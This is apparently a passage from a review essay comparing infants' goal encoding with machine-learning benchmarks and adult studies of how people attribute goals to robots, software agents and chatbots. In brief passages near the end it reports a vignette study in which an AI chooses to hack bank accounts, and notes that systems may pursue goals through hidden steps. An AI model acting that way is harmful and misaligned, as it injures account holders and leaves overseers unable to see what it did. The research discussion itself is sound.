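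Shoji Itakura and colleagues used the procedure in 2008 with a humanoid robot and children aged two to three. The robot moved as if to put beads in a cup but missed. Children completed the action only if the robot had made eye contact, so its appearance alone didn't lead them to act on its apparent intention. But a machine needs something like eyes to make eye contact, so the result doesn't fully separate the effect of the robot's appearance from that of its behaviour. Eye contact may also have made the children more willing to join in, rather than better at recognising the robot's apparent goal.

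Toddlers also copy robots' successful actions, in person and on a screen. They do so more as they get older, and in one experiment those who had interacted more with the robot beforehand were more likely to copy it. But toddlers copy people more than robots. A child who understands a robot's goal might still prefer to copy people because she thinks their actions are more useful to her.

### When answers and expectations differ

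A six-month-old expects a robot to take the shortest way to its destination, but an eight-year-old may say that the robot doesn't want anything. The eight-year-old may still make the same prediction as the infant and add that the robot is only following a program, so the difference doesn't have to mean that children lose an early belief in robots' goals. Csibra and Gergely think that even adults usually predict actions without considering anyone's mind.

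A child may also show the opposite mismatch, saying that Alexa decides what to play but having no expectation about what it will do next, apart from answering. The usual infant tasks are hard to adapt to a speaker, because it doesn't move along a path, face obstacles or reach for anything. But a speaker can cause events, so an infant could watch it repeatedly turn on one of two lamps after somebody talks to it, then see the lamps swap places. If she looked longer when the other lamp came on, that would suggest she had linked the speaker to a particular lamp, though she might attribute the goal to the person who asked.

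With older children, researchers could directly compare what children predict with what they say. A four-year-old could watch a robot vacuum cleaner go round a box to reach some crumbs, point to where it will go once the box is removed, and say whether it wants the crumbs. The same child could hear a smart speaker find a song after two failed attempts, predict what it would do if another attempt failed, and say whether it was trying to find the song. If children predicted both machines' behaviour equally well but said that only the speaker was trying, their answers would probably depend on its voice rather than on whether they could recognise a goal.

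## How machines without bodies do on infant goal tasks

Researchers can also show a machine a reach instead of having it perform one. A program that learns only from video has never reached for anything, so its results are evidence about whether encoding a goal requires experience of acting.

The main test is the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of animations based on infant experiments. Guessing would score 50 per cent on its version of the two-object reaching task. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) reports about 82 per cent on this task for a network that learned only from video. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) reports 99.7 per cent for a program with planning built into it. Nobody seems to have published scores on this benchmark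 for the much larger models of 2025 and 2026.

Researchers have mostly tested newer video models on physics rather than goals. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting parts of ordinary videos. It distinguished possible events from impossible ones 98 per cent of the time on one benchmark and 62 per cent on another. Even a version trained on one week of video did better than chance. So a network can form some infant-like expectations about objects from video alone, although *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that visual data may not be enough.

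These scores also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 scored 41, 57 or 78 per cent on one physics test, depending on the method used to read an answer from its internal activity. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) examines which part of a video produces a model's surprise.

### From toys to moving shapes

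*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand and toys with coloured shapes in a grid, seen from above. In its version of Woodward's task, one shape (the agent) moves eight times to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places for the usual new-goal and new-path trials. Another task is based on the jumping circle. The rest test expectations about whether a goal belongs to one agent, what an agent does when it can't get to its usual object, and whether it fetches a key only when a barrier makes the key necessary.

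Infants bring months of experience to an experiment, but these networks start with almost none, so the benchmark includes 28,000 practice episodes in which agents always behave as expected. In some, the agent keeps choosing the same one of two nearby objects, wherever they are. In others, it travels further to a single object. To pass the benchmark's version of Woodward's task, a network has to combine what it learned from both kinds of episode.

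At each step, the network predicts the agent's next move or the next frame of the video. Gandhi and colleagues use its errors as a counterpart to looking time:

surprise = largest prediction error at any step of the trial

A network's score is the percentage of trial pairs in which its surprise is greater for the new goal than for the new path. A score far below 50% means the network consistently predicts that the agent will return to the old place.

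### Infants and networks watch the same animations

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the animations to 11-month-olds over video calls. Their first experiment tested 26 infants on two tasks, with 24 sessions for each. The second was preregistered and tested 58 infants, 32 of whom completed all six tasks. The table gives the second experiment's results.

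| Task | Event that might surprise infants | Sessions | Looked longer at it? | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal object | agent goes to the other object | 48 | yes | 0.049 |
| Goal of one agent | the original agent, not a new one, goes to the other object | 49 | no | 0.071 |
| Blocked object | agent changes object although its usual one is still accessible | 47 | no | 0.891 |
| Efficient agent | agent takes a needless detour | 47 | yes | 0.008 |
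| Wasteful agent | agent goes on taking needless detours | 49 | no | 0.119 |
| Key and barrier | agent fetches a key it doesn't need | 48 | no | 0.853 |

Infants also passed the goal-object and efficient-agent tasks in the first experiment. The goal-object result only just reached significance both times (p = 0.040 in the first experiment), but two such results are more convincing than one. The results show that infants can encode goals for faceless shapes seen from an unfamiliar angle, but 11-month-olds have been reaching for things for months, so we can't conclude that infants could do this without experience of acting.

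Stojnić and colleagues trained three networks on the practice episodes and tested them on the same videos. None passed the goal-object task. One predicted that the agent would return to the old place, and the other two showed no clear preference. All three passed the efficient-agent task by a wider margin than the infants did.

Some of the networks' other successes had simpler explanations. One network made larger errors when the agent switched objects even though its usual one was still accessible. It may only have learned that agents go to objects and that barriers block them, which makes the agent's destination easier to predict when only one object is accessible. The networks also seemed to pass the key task when the barrier was gone, but they failed when it was still there and no longer in the way.

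Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks' performance was very different from the infants'. They put looking times and prediction errors on a common scale and calculated the average distance between them. The three networks were 0.30 to 0.49 away from the infants, while a hypothetical model with no expectations was only 0.14 away. But infants' looking times vary so much that their average preferences are small, so this measure favours models with weak expectations. Even a model that confidently passed every task could end up further from the infants than one that expected nothing.

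Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may have failed because they took the rearranged barriers for a new place, or did not understand what the key did. The infants may therefore have known more than these displays showed. The same could be true of a network, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the networks' failures.

### A different network passes

On the full benchmark, the network that predicted the agent would go to the old place scored only 26 per cent on the goal-object task. Its prediction fits the eight familiar trials, in which the agent could have been pursuing either a place or an object, just as the standard reaching task fits both readings for three-month-olds. But the practice episodes had shown agents pursuing objects wherever the objects were. The other two networks mostly predicted that the agent would go to the closer object.

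Hein and Diepold used the same practice episodes to train a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another, and it learned that goals are usually objects. It saw only video, with no separate record of the agent's moves, and had about 770,000 adjustable parameters, fewer than two of the failed networks had. Its success suggests that watching can be enough to learn this, and that the earlier networks failed because of their design rather than because they had no experience of acting.

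Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, tried another design, IRENE. It gets the agent's past moves and, in place of raw video, a description of each scene that labels the agent, the objects and their positions. The table compares scores in per cent. The transformer's figures use its largest error, as the benchmark does, whereas the 82 per cent uses its average error.

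| Task | First three networks | Video transformer | IRENE | Built-in planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal object | 26–48 | 81 | 49 | 99.7 |
| Goal of one agent | 48–50 | 49 | 75 | 99.2 |
| Efficient agent, familiar detour | 93–99 | 98 | 98 | 94.9 |
| Key, when a barrier may block the object | 47–63 | 64 | 84 | 99.7 |

IRENE did better on tasks that required linking a goal to a particular agent or accounting for barriers, but it performed at chance on the task the transformer passed. None of these learned networks did well on every task.

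It's also unclear whether the transformer represents goals. When Hein and Diepold removed parts of its input one at a time, in 53 per cent of cases the part that mattered most came from the last two frames of the familiar trial. The transformer did almost as well after one familiar trial as after eight. It may simply link the agent with the object the agent ends up beside, which is roughly what infants do according to the association view. The one-object control would help test this, but the benchmark doesn't include it.

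The transformer relied on shortcuts in the key task. It usually predicted that the key would disappear on the agent's first step, even when the key was far away. In the practice episodes, the key had always been right next to the agent.

### Programs that already know about planning

Tan and colleagues' program uses inverse planning to estimate which object each agent prefers and how efficiently it acts, so it can learn that a particular agent wastes effort. Inverse planning assumes that agents have goals, which gives the program an advantage over networks that have to learn this from examples.

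But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the program gets the positions and identities of the shapes instead of having to find them in a video. Its creators also tuned its measure of surprise on artificial episodes, and Bortoletto and colleagues left the program out of their own comparison partly because those episodes resembled the test.

A more important limitation for the debate about infants is that, in this program, an agent's goal is always one of the objects. The program can't represent a goal of reaching a place. So its near-perfect score doesn't explain how infants come to expect objects to be goals, which is what seems to change between three and five months.

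*AGENT*, a benchmark from the same period, shows more clearly what built-in knowledge contributes. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) made 8,400 three-dimensional animations of shapes that jump walls, climb ramps and cross gaps. The tests cover preferences for objects, efficient action, hidden obstacles, and whether an agent prefers the thing it will work harder to get. They compared a network that learned from examples with a program called BIPaCK, which combines planning with a simulation of physics. A single adult was right about 91 per cent of the time.

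| Training | Learned network | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of trial | 90% | 96% |
| One type of trial left out of each scenario | 65% | 94% |
| One whole scenario left out | 71% | 94% |

The learned network scored 90 per cent overall but 57 per cent on the trials most like Woodward's, where both objects were equally easy to reach. BIPaCK scored 97 per cent on those trials. The network was right every time when the less preferred object was behind a harder obstacle. It could get those trials right without using the agent's preference, by predicting that the agent would avoid that obstacle.

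These results support the general-principles view in one respect, because expectations about goals and effort carry over to new situations better than patterns learned from a limited set of examples. The results don't show where infants get such expectations, because Shu and colleagues wrote them into BIPaCK, including the assumption that goals are objects.

### What a machine's success would show

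The transformer's success is good evidence that a system can respond like an infant in the two-object task without ever acting. But it doesn't show that infants learn the same way, and they might still learn from their own actions.

The transformer also saw far more of these animations than the infants did. In thousands of episodes, it saw agents choose the same object in different places. This fits the suggestion that infants could learn what reaches are for by watching people, if they saw enough informative examples. We can't conclude from this whether infants see enough of them in their first few months.

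Larger models are harder to interpret as evidence because they learn from people. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and can be used to anticipate actions, among other things. Much of what it learned about actions presumably comes from video of people with bodies and goals. Models trained on text have even more help, since people often write down what somebody wanted and why. A supporter of the own-action view could fairly say that such models inherited knowledge people gained by acting.

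That reply works better for models trained on text than for models trained on video, because infants can't read explanations of why someone reached for a cup, but they do watch people reach for cups. If a model trained only on silent video of people learned to encode goals, that would suggest that watching can provide the necessary information, even if infants also get it by acting.

### What a machine's failure would show

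A model's failure on these tasks would be weak evidence that a system needs a body, because the cause could be unsuitable design or training, or an inability to see the display properly. A model that can't keep track of which shape moved will fail a goal task however well it can infer goals. *BabyVision* (2026) tested models that take in both pictures and text on 388 questions about basic visual abilities, and found them 44 per cent behind people. Those results are from January 2026, and newer models may do better.

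A model with weak basic abilities isn't necessarily bad at recognising intentions. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 models on 12 concepts that children acquire early. The models did worse on simple abilities than on complex ones, and increasing model size improved the simple ones less, or not at all. A related paper, *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025), classes understanding intentions as a complex ability. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) also found that models were better at working out what people intend than what people can see from their own position. Infants seem to develop in a different order, so it is risky to infer how they learn from what these models do badly.

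A fairer test of the own-action view would compare two copies of the same model. V-JEPA 2 already trains on a small amount of robot data after its video training, so that it can plan a robot's movements. Researchers could let one copy control a robot arm and give the other only video of the same movements, much as Gerson and Woodward paired infants who used sticky mittens with infants who watched. They would then show both copies a person reaching for one of two toys, and also run the one-object control. If only the copy that had controlled the arm encoded the person's goal, that would be evidence that acting teaches something that watching the same movements does not.

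## What each view predicts about AI systems unlike people

The AI systems discussed so far have been observers. When an AI system acts, people have to work out what it is trying to do, and the three views differ on when people will see its actions as goal-directed. Nobody developed these views to explain how adults see AI, so applying them takes some extra assumptions.

A robot arm has a body, but not a human one. A software agent may be visible only through its effects on a screen, such as files opening or tickets being booked. Most chatbot users see only text.

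### Predictions for an arm, an agent and a chatbot

On the strict own-action view, people see a goal in a movement only if they have a motor program for it. A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper might meet this condition, because its grasp looks a little like a hand's, but an arm that lifts things with a suction cup should not. A moving cursor is a borderline case for anyone who has used a mouse. Chatbots and agents that change files in the background give the observer no movement to match. People should therefore rarely see goals in these systems without prompting.

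Gerson and Woodward's looser version requires only that the observer can compare the system's action with one of their own. Someone who has chased opponents through a computer game could recognise the same tactic in a program. Using a system should also help, as practice with a cane helped ten-month-olds. The chatbot becomes one of the easiest cases, because people write messages every day to get things done, and a chatbot's messages look like theirs.

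On the general-principles view, the system's form shouldn't matter, but the observer needs evidence of what else the system could have done. Suppose a woman watches a software agent book a slow, cheap train and wonders whether its goal is to save money or time. She gives each goal a probability of 0.5 and expects the agent to pick the train that suits its goal 90 per cent of the time. If she can see that a fast, expensive train was available, the booking raises her estimate that the goal is to save money to 0.9. If the slow train was the only one running, the agent would have booked it whatever its goal, so her estimate stays at 0.5. If she sees only the ticket, she can't tell which conclusion to draw. Infants in the one-object control saw an agent approach the only object there was, which is similar to seeing the software agent book the only train.

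A chatbot can show equifinality too. It might steer three different conversations towards the same hotel, trying a new argument whenever the user objects. But a user who reads only one short conversation won't see this pattern. Efficiency is even harder to judge, because readers don't know how much effort a chatbot needs to produce a sentence. A person who gives a long, roundabout answer probably has a reason for the extra effort, but a long answer from a chatbot is much weaker evidence of a reason.

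The association view predicts that people will see goals where events resemble familiar actions and have conspicuous effects. They should more readily see a goal when a robot arm lifts a box than when it only touches one, and when an agent fills the screen with activity than when it works silently. They should also see goals in a chatbot's text, because it resembles messages from people, who usually want something. For adults, this view explains what brings the idea of a goal to mind, but not where they got the idea.

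| View | Robot arm | Software agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-action, strict | if it moves somewhat like a human arm | rarely | rarely |
| Own-action, looser | more after comparison or practice | if its tactics resemble the observer's | readily |
| General principles | if it chooses, adapts or takes efficient routes | if its options and obstacles are visible | if it pursues one end in different ways |
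| Association | if it visibly moves things | if its effects are conspicuous and familiar | readily, and more with use |

### Why adults' answers are weak evidence about infants

Nearly all the evidence on these systems comes from adults, and researchers usually ask them questions instead of measuring how long they look. An infant watching a box has only its behaviour and her past experience to go on, while an adult also has language, theories about how machines work, and what companies and journalists have said about the product.

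What adults say about a robot may also differ from their intuitive response to it. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* contrasts people's intuitive tendency to treat robots as if they had minds with their stated opinion that robots are programmed machines. An adult who gives a robot a low rating may still have seen a goal in its movement at first.

In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) showed 598 adults pairs of maze-solving agents, together with the programs that controlled them, and asked which program was better. The adults' choices depended on how the program worked as well as on how the agent performed. Infants can't use how a program works to distinguish two agents that move in the same way.

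Descriptions can change adults' judgements even when the system stays the same. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or a short one that presented language models, the systems behind chatbots, as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, including having intentions. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the others, and a second study of 604 people nine months later found the same result.

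The companion video described language models as having agency and intentions, so viewers may partly have repeated what they had just heard. A weaker message may not change people's answers. In Stone (2025), *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, 529 people rated ChatGPT after reading a news story that used either humanlike or computational metaphors, and the choice of metaphor made no difference to their ratings.

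A study of adults can show which cues adults respond to, but it provides little evidence about how infants first come to see goals. For example, even if adults readily see a goal in the movements of a suction arm, the own-action view of infancy could still be right, because those adults have used tools for decades.

### Robots with different looks and different behaviour

The best test of behaviour without human form is Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026), *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*. The researchers filmed small robots that were little more than boxes on wheels, and called them "entities" to avoid suggesting that they had minds. In each of five experiments, 80 British adults watched two robots behave differently and then rated both on scales that included agency.

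The table gives the differences in agency ratings in standard deviations, calculated by dividing each reported t-value by the square root of the number of participants.

| First robot | Second robot | Rated higher for agency | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pushed the cubes it ran into | stopped when it touched a cube | second | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| always stopped between the two closest boxes | stopped beside various other boxes | first | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
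| took the shorter path | took the longer path | first | 0.26 | 0.024 |
| took a better path on its second trip | repeated its mistake | first | 0.65 | below 0.001 |

In the fifth experiment, one robot stayed among cubes of one colour while the other crossed between colours. People did not reliably see the two as behaving differently, so the researchers didn't analyse the agency ratings.

These results support the general-principles view. Adults rated a box as more of an agent when it chose consistently or took an efficient route, even though its body stayed the same. The first experiment is hard to explain on a simple association view, because the robot with the more conspicuous effect got the lower rating. But people may have thought that robot was bumping into things by accident, so the result doesn't show that effects never help.

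In the efficiency experiment, people rated the robot that took the longer path as more humanlike (49 against 33 on a scale of 0 to 100) but lower for agency. They also thought it moved at a more humanlike speed. If people attributed agency by judging how much a thing resembles themselves, they should have rated the more humanlike robot higher for agency too.

It is less clear which cue produced each effect. The cue the researchers call equifinality was closer to a consistent choice of place, since the two robots differed in where they ended up. The robot that learned also ended up taking the more efficient route, so the effect of learning is hard to separate from that of efficiency. People thought the robot that kept choosing the same gap was better at affecting its surroundings, although neither robot in that experiment touched anything. Pohl and colleagues compare this to the halo effect,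 in which people assume that somebody with one good quality has others. The ratings may therefore reflect a general impression of a capable machine more than a judgement about its goal.

A robot's appearance still affects the explanations people expect from it. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 British adults a picture of one of three household robots: a machine with a single gripper arm, a small humanoid or a lifelike android. The adults read about household tasks the robot had done, which were the same for all three robots, and wrote the explanation they would expect from it. They credited the robot with a mental capacity in 64 per cent of explanations for the machine with the gripper, 72 per cent for the humanoid and 74 per cent for the android.

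People explained even the least humanlike robot's behavior mostly in mental terms, and a more humanlike appearance increased such explanations only slightly. How often they attributed a desire to the robot did not vary reliably with its looks (a correlation of 0.06, p = 0.416), though with 180 people the true correlation could be as high as about 0.2. Kopecka and Such also counted explanations such as "To keep the plant healthy" as desires. That explanation doesn't require the robot to have a mind, so people may have been attributing purposes to these robots without attributing wishes to them.

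However, nobody in this study saw a robot move. A sentence saying that a robot suggested a popular café already implies a purpose, so the wording may have provided much of the evidence of purpose that behaviour provides in an infant experiment. Kopecka and Such contrast their results with an older study in which people rated robots' minds directly, without considering what the robots could do. They credited a robot with a mind only once it looked sufficiently human.

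In other studies, a robot's movement varies while its body stays the same. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), ten people watched a robot arm pick something up with different timing. They thought the arm was more intelligent when it paused longer before lifting. Efficiency can't explain this, because a pause slows the action. People may have taken the pause as a sign of thought, perhaps because they pause to think themselves, which would fit the looser own-action view. But with ten people and many comparisons, the finding could easily be due to chance.

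*The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent* varied both eye contact and whether the agent looked humanlike or robotic. Eye contact affected whether people thought the agent was trying to communicate, about equally for both kinds of agent. But the robots' eyes were built much like human ones, and earlier studies using robots with simpler eyes did find differences. A machine may only need to look human in the part that gives the cue.

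### Agents on a screen

In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), adults watched programs learn by trial and error. In the first study, nine people thought aloud while a cartoon figure learned to cross a frozen lake drawn as a grid. Only 23 of their 264 statements were about its goals, and more were about what it knew or how it made decisions. One person thought it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the program's reward did not include safety.

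In the second study, 34 people watched a simulated cleaning robot cross a room and a simulated robot arm push a box of medicine across a table. They readily named goals for both, such as moving the box to its target quickly or accurately. Early on, some thought the robots were trying to learn about their surroundings, but such answers almost disappeared as the robots improved. This fits the idea that people revise the goal they attribute as behaviour changes. The evidence is limited because the researchers told people each robot's objectives beforehand and then asked directly what goals it had. Still, some people answered that a robot seemed to have no goal.

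People who play against an agent can compare its actions with their own. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of program and chose the kind they found most humanlike. Nine chose the agents that planned with a language model, five chose those trained entirely by trial and error, and one chose those that followed a more traditional game-playing method. Skill alone doesn't explain the votes, because the trial-and-error agents got more votes than the traditional ones but won only 1 per cent of their games, compared with 13 per cent.

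Players said they noticed agents adapting to them, as the general-principles view would predict. They also said the agents "seemed to match how I played the game", which is closer to what the looser own-action view would predict. An agent that adapts to a player may end up playing like that player, so a better test would separate the two. Some agents could adapt by using tactics the player never uses, and others could copy the player's style without adapting. Players would also have to say what each agent was trying to do, since an agent can seem humanlike without having an obvious goal.

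Choice matters even when people only read about an agent. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told people a story in which an AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts. They varied who chose the goal of making money and who chose hacking as the means. People rated from 0 to 100 how far the AI and its user had caused the losses and could have foreseen them.

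| Who chose | AI: cause | User: cause | AI: foresight | User: foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 51.9 | 81.0 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 68.9 | 42.3 |
| AI chose goal and means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 69.3 | 41.3 |

People gave the AI higher ratings when it chose the means, but choosing its own goal as well did not further change how much they thought it had caused the losses. The general-principles view can explain this, because choosing a means already relates an action to an end, whoever set that end. But the story also differed in that the user had asked for a crime in the first version, which gives people a separate reason to hold the user responsible.

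When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the person did the hacking, people consistently judged the human to be more of a cause. The story showed no bodies or movements, so physical resemblance can't explain this. People may believe that humans are freer to refuse. But these are judgements of cause and blame, and the story told people who had chosen what, so they didn't have to infer a goal from the agent's behaviour.

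Researchers have barely studied how people infer goals from the actions of software alone. *Perceiving Intentions in Artificial Agents*, a current doctoral project at Utrecht University, is about this question. According to the project's description, earlier work often made the task easier by giving AI agents a human form. A direct test could use the train example. All participants would see the same bookings, but only half would see the trains the agent had passed over. On the general-principles view, that half should be much better at predicting the agent's next booking.

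Prediction is also the main practical reason to attribute a goal. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents trade off honesty against other aims, argues that the second half of an agent's work is far easier to predict from the first if we suppose the agent has a goal. Several goals may still fit the agent's actions so far. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. As with repeated reaches for a bear on the left, an observer needs to see a case where the two goals would lead to different actions.

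### Systems known only through text

Chatbots are the hardest case for the strict own-action view because they have no visible body or movement. In Stone's study, people still rated ChatGPT higher on thinking than infants, animals and robots, though not higher than adults. But as with children's opinion of Alexa, people can think a machine is clever without thinking that it wants anything.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish the experience people attribute to language models, such as emotions, from intelligence, such as planning. Goals are closer to planning, so surveys about whether chatbots are conscious reveal little about whether people see goals in what chatbots write.

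The best evidence on familiarity is a survey described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Most people in a representative sample of Americans attributed at least some experience to ChatGPT, and those who used it more often attributed more. The association view and the looser own-action view both predict a similar pattern for goals. But the survey measured attributions of experience, not goals, and people who already think ChatGPT has a mind may use it more because they enjoy it more.

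People's beliefs about the writer also affect how they read a text. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), people recognised irony from both an AI companion and a human. But when a remark didn't fit the situation, they were less likely to think the AI had meant it than the human, and more likely to think the AI had misunderstood. Two of their brain responses to irony were also weaker for the AI. On the inverse-planning model, this makes sense if they expected an AI to make more mistakes.

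None of these studies tested the cues that matter most on the general-principles view, such as whether a chatbot keeps pursuing the same goal after a user objects. Even a good test would face a difficulty that infant experiments avoid. Csibra and Gergely's infants could infer a missing goal because they could see both the action and the situation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food, and infer from its actions what it believes. With a language model, they may know neither its goals nor its beliefs. It is also hard to separate what a chatbot does from what it says. If it writes that it only wants to help, that sentence both reports a goal and is part of the behaviour that the goal is supposed to explain.

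### Seeing goals that aren't there, and missing ones that are

The cues people use to recognise goals can mislead them, because they can be present when a system has no goal and hidden when it has one. Pohl's box on wheels seemed to learn from its mistakes, but a person was steering it by remote control. Pohl and colleagues also cite a study in which people read intentions into a door that opened at different speeds and in different ways. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such impressions can come from the observer's habits of interpretation rather than from any ability of the system. A system can also pursue a goal through steps that nobody sees. In Carro and Lagnado's story, readers knew that the AI had chosen to hack bank accounts. A user who had asked it for money and saw only the money arrive would have seen no detour, obstacle or rejected option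 from which to work out what it had done.
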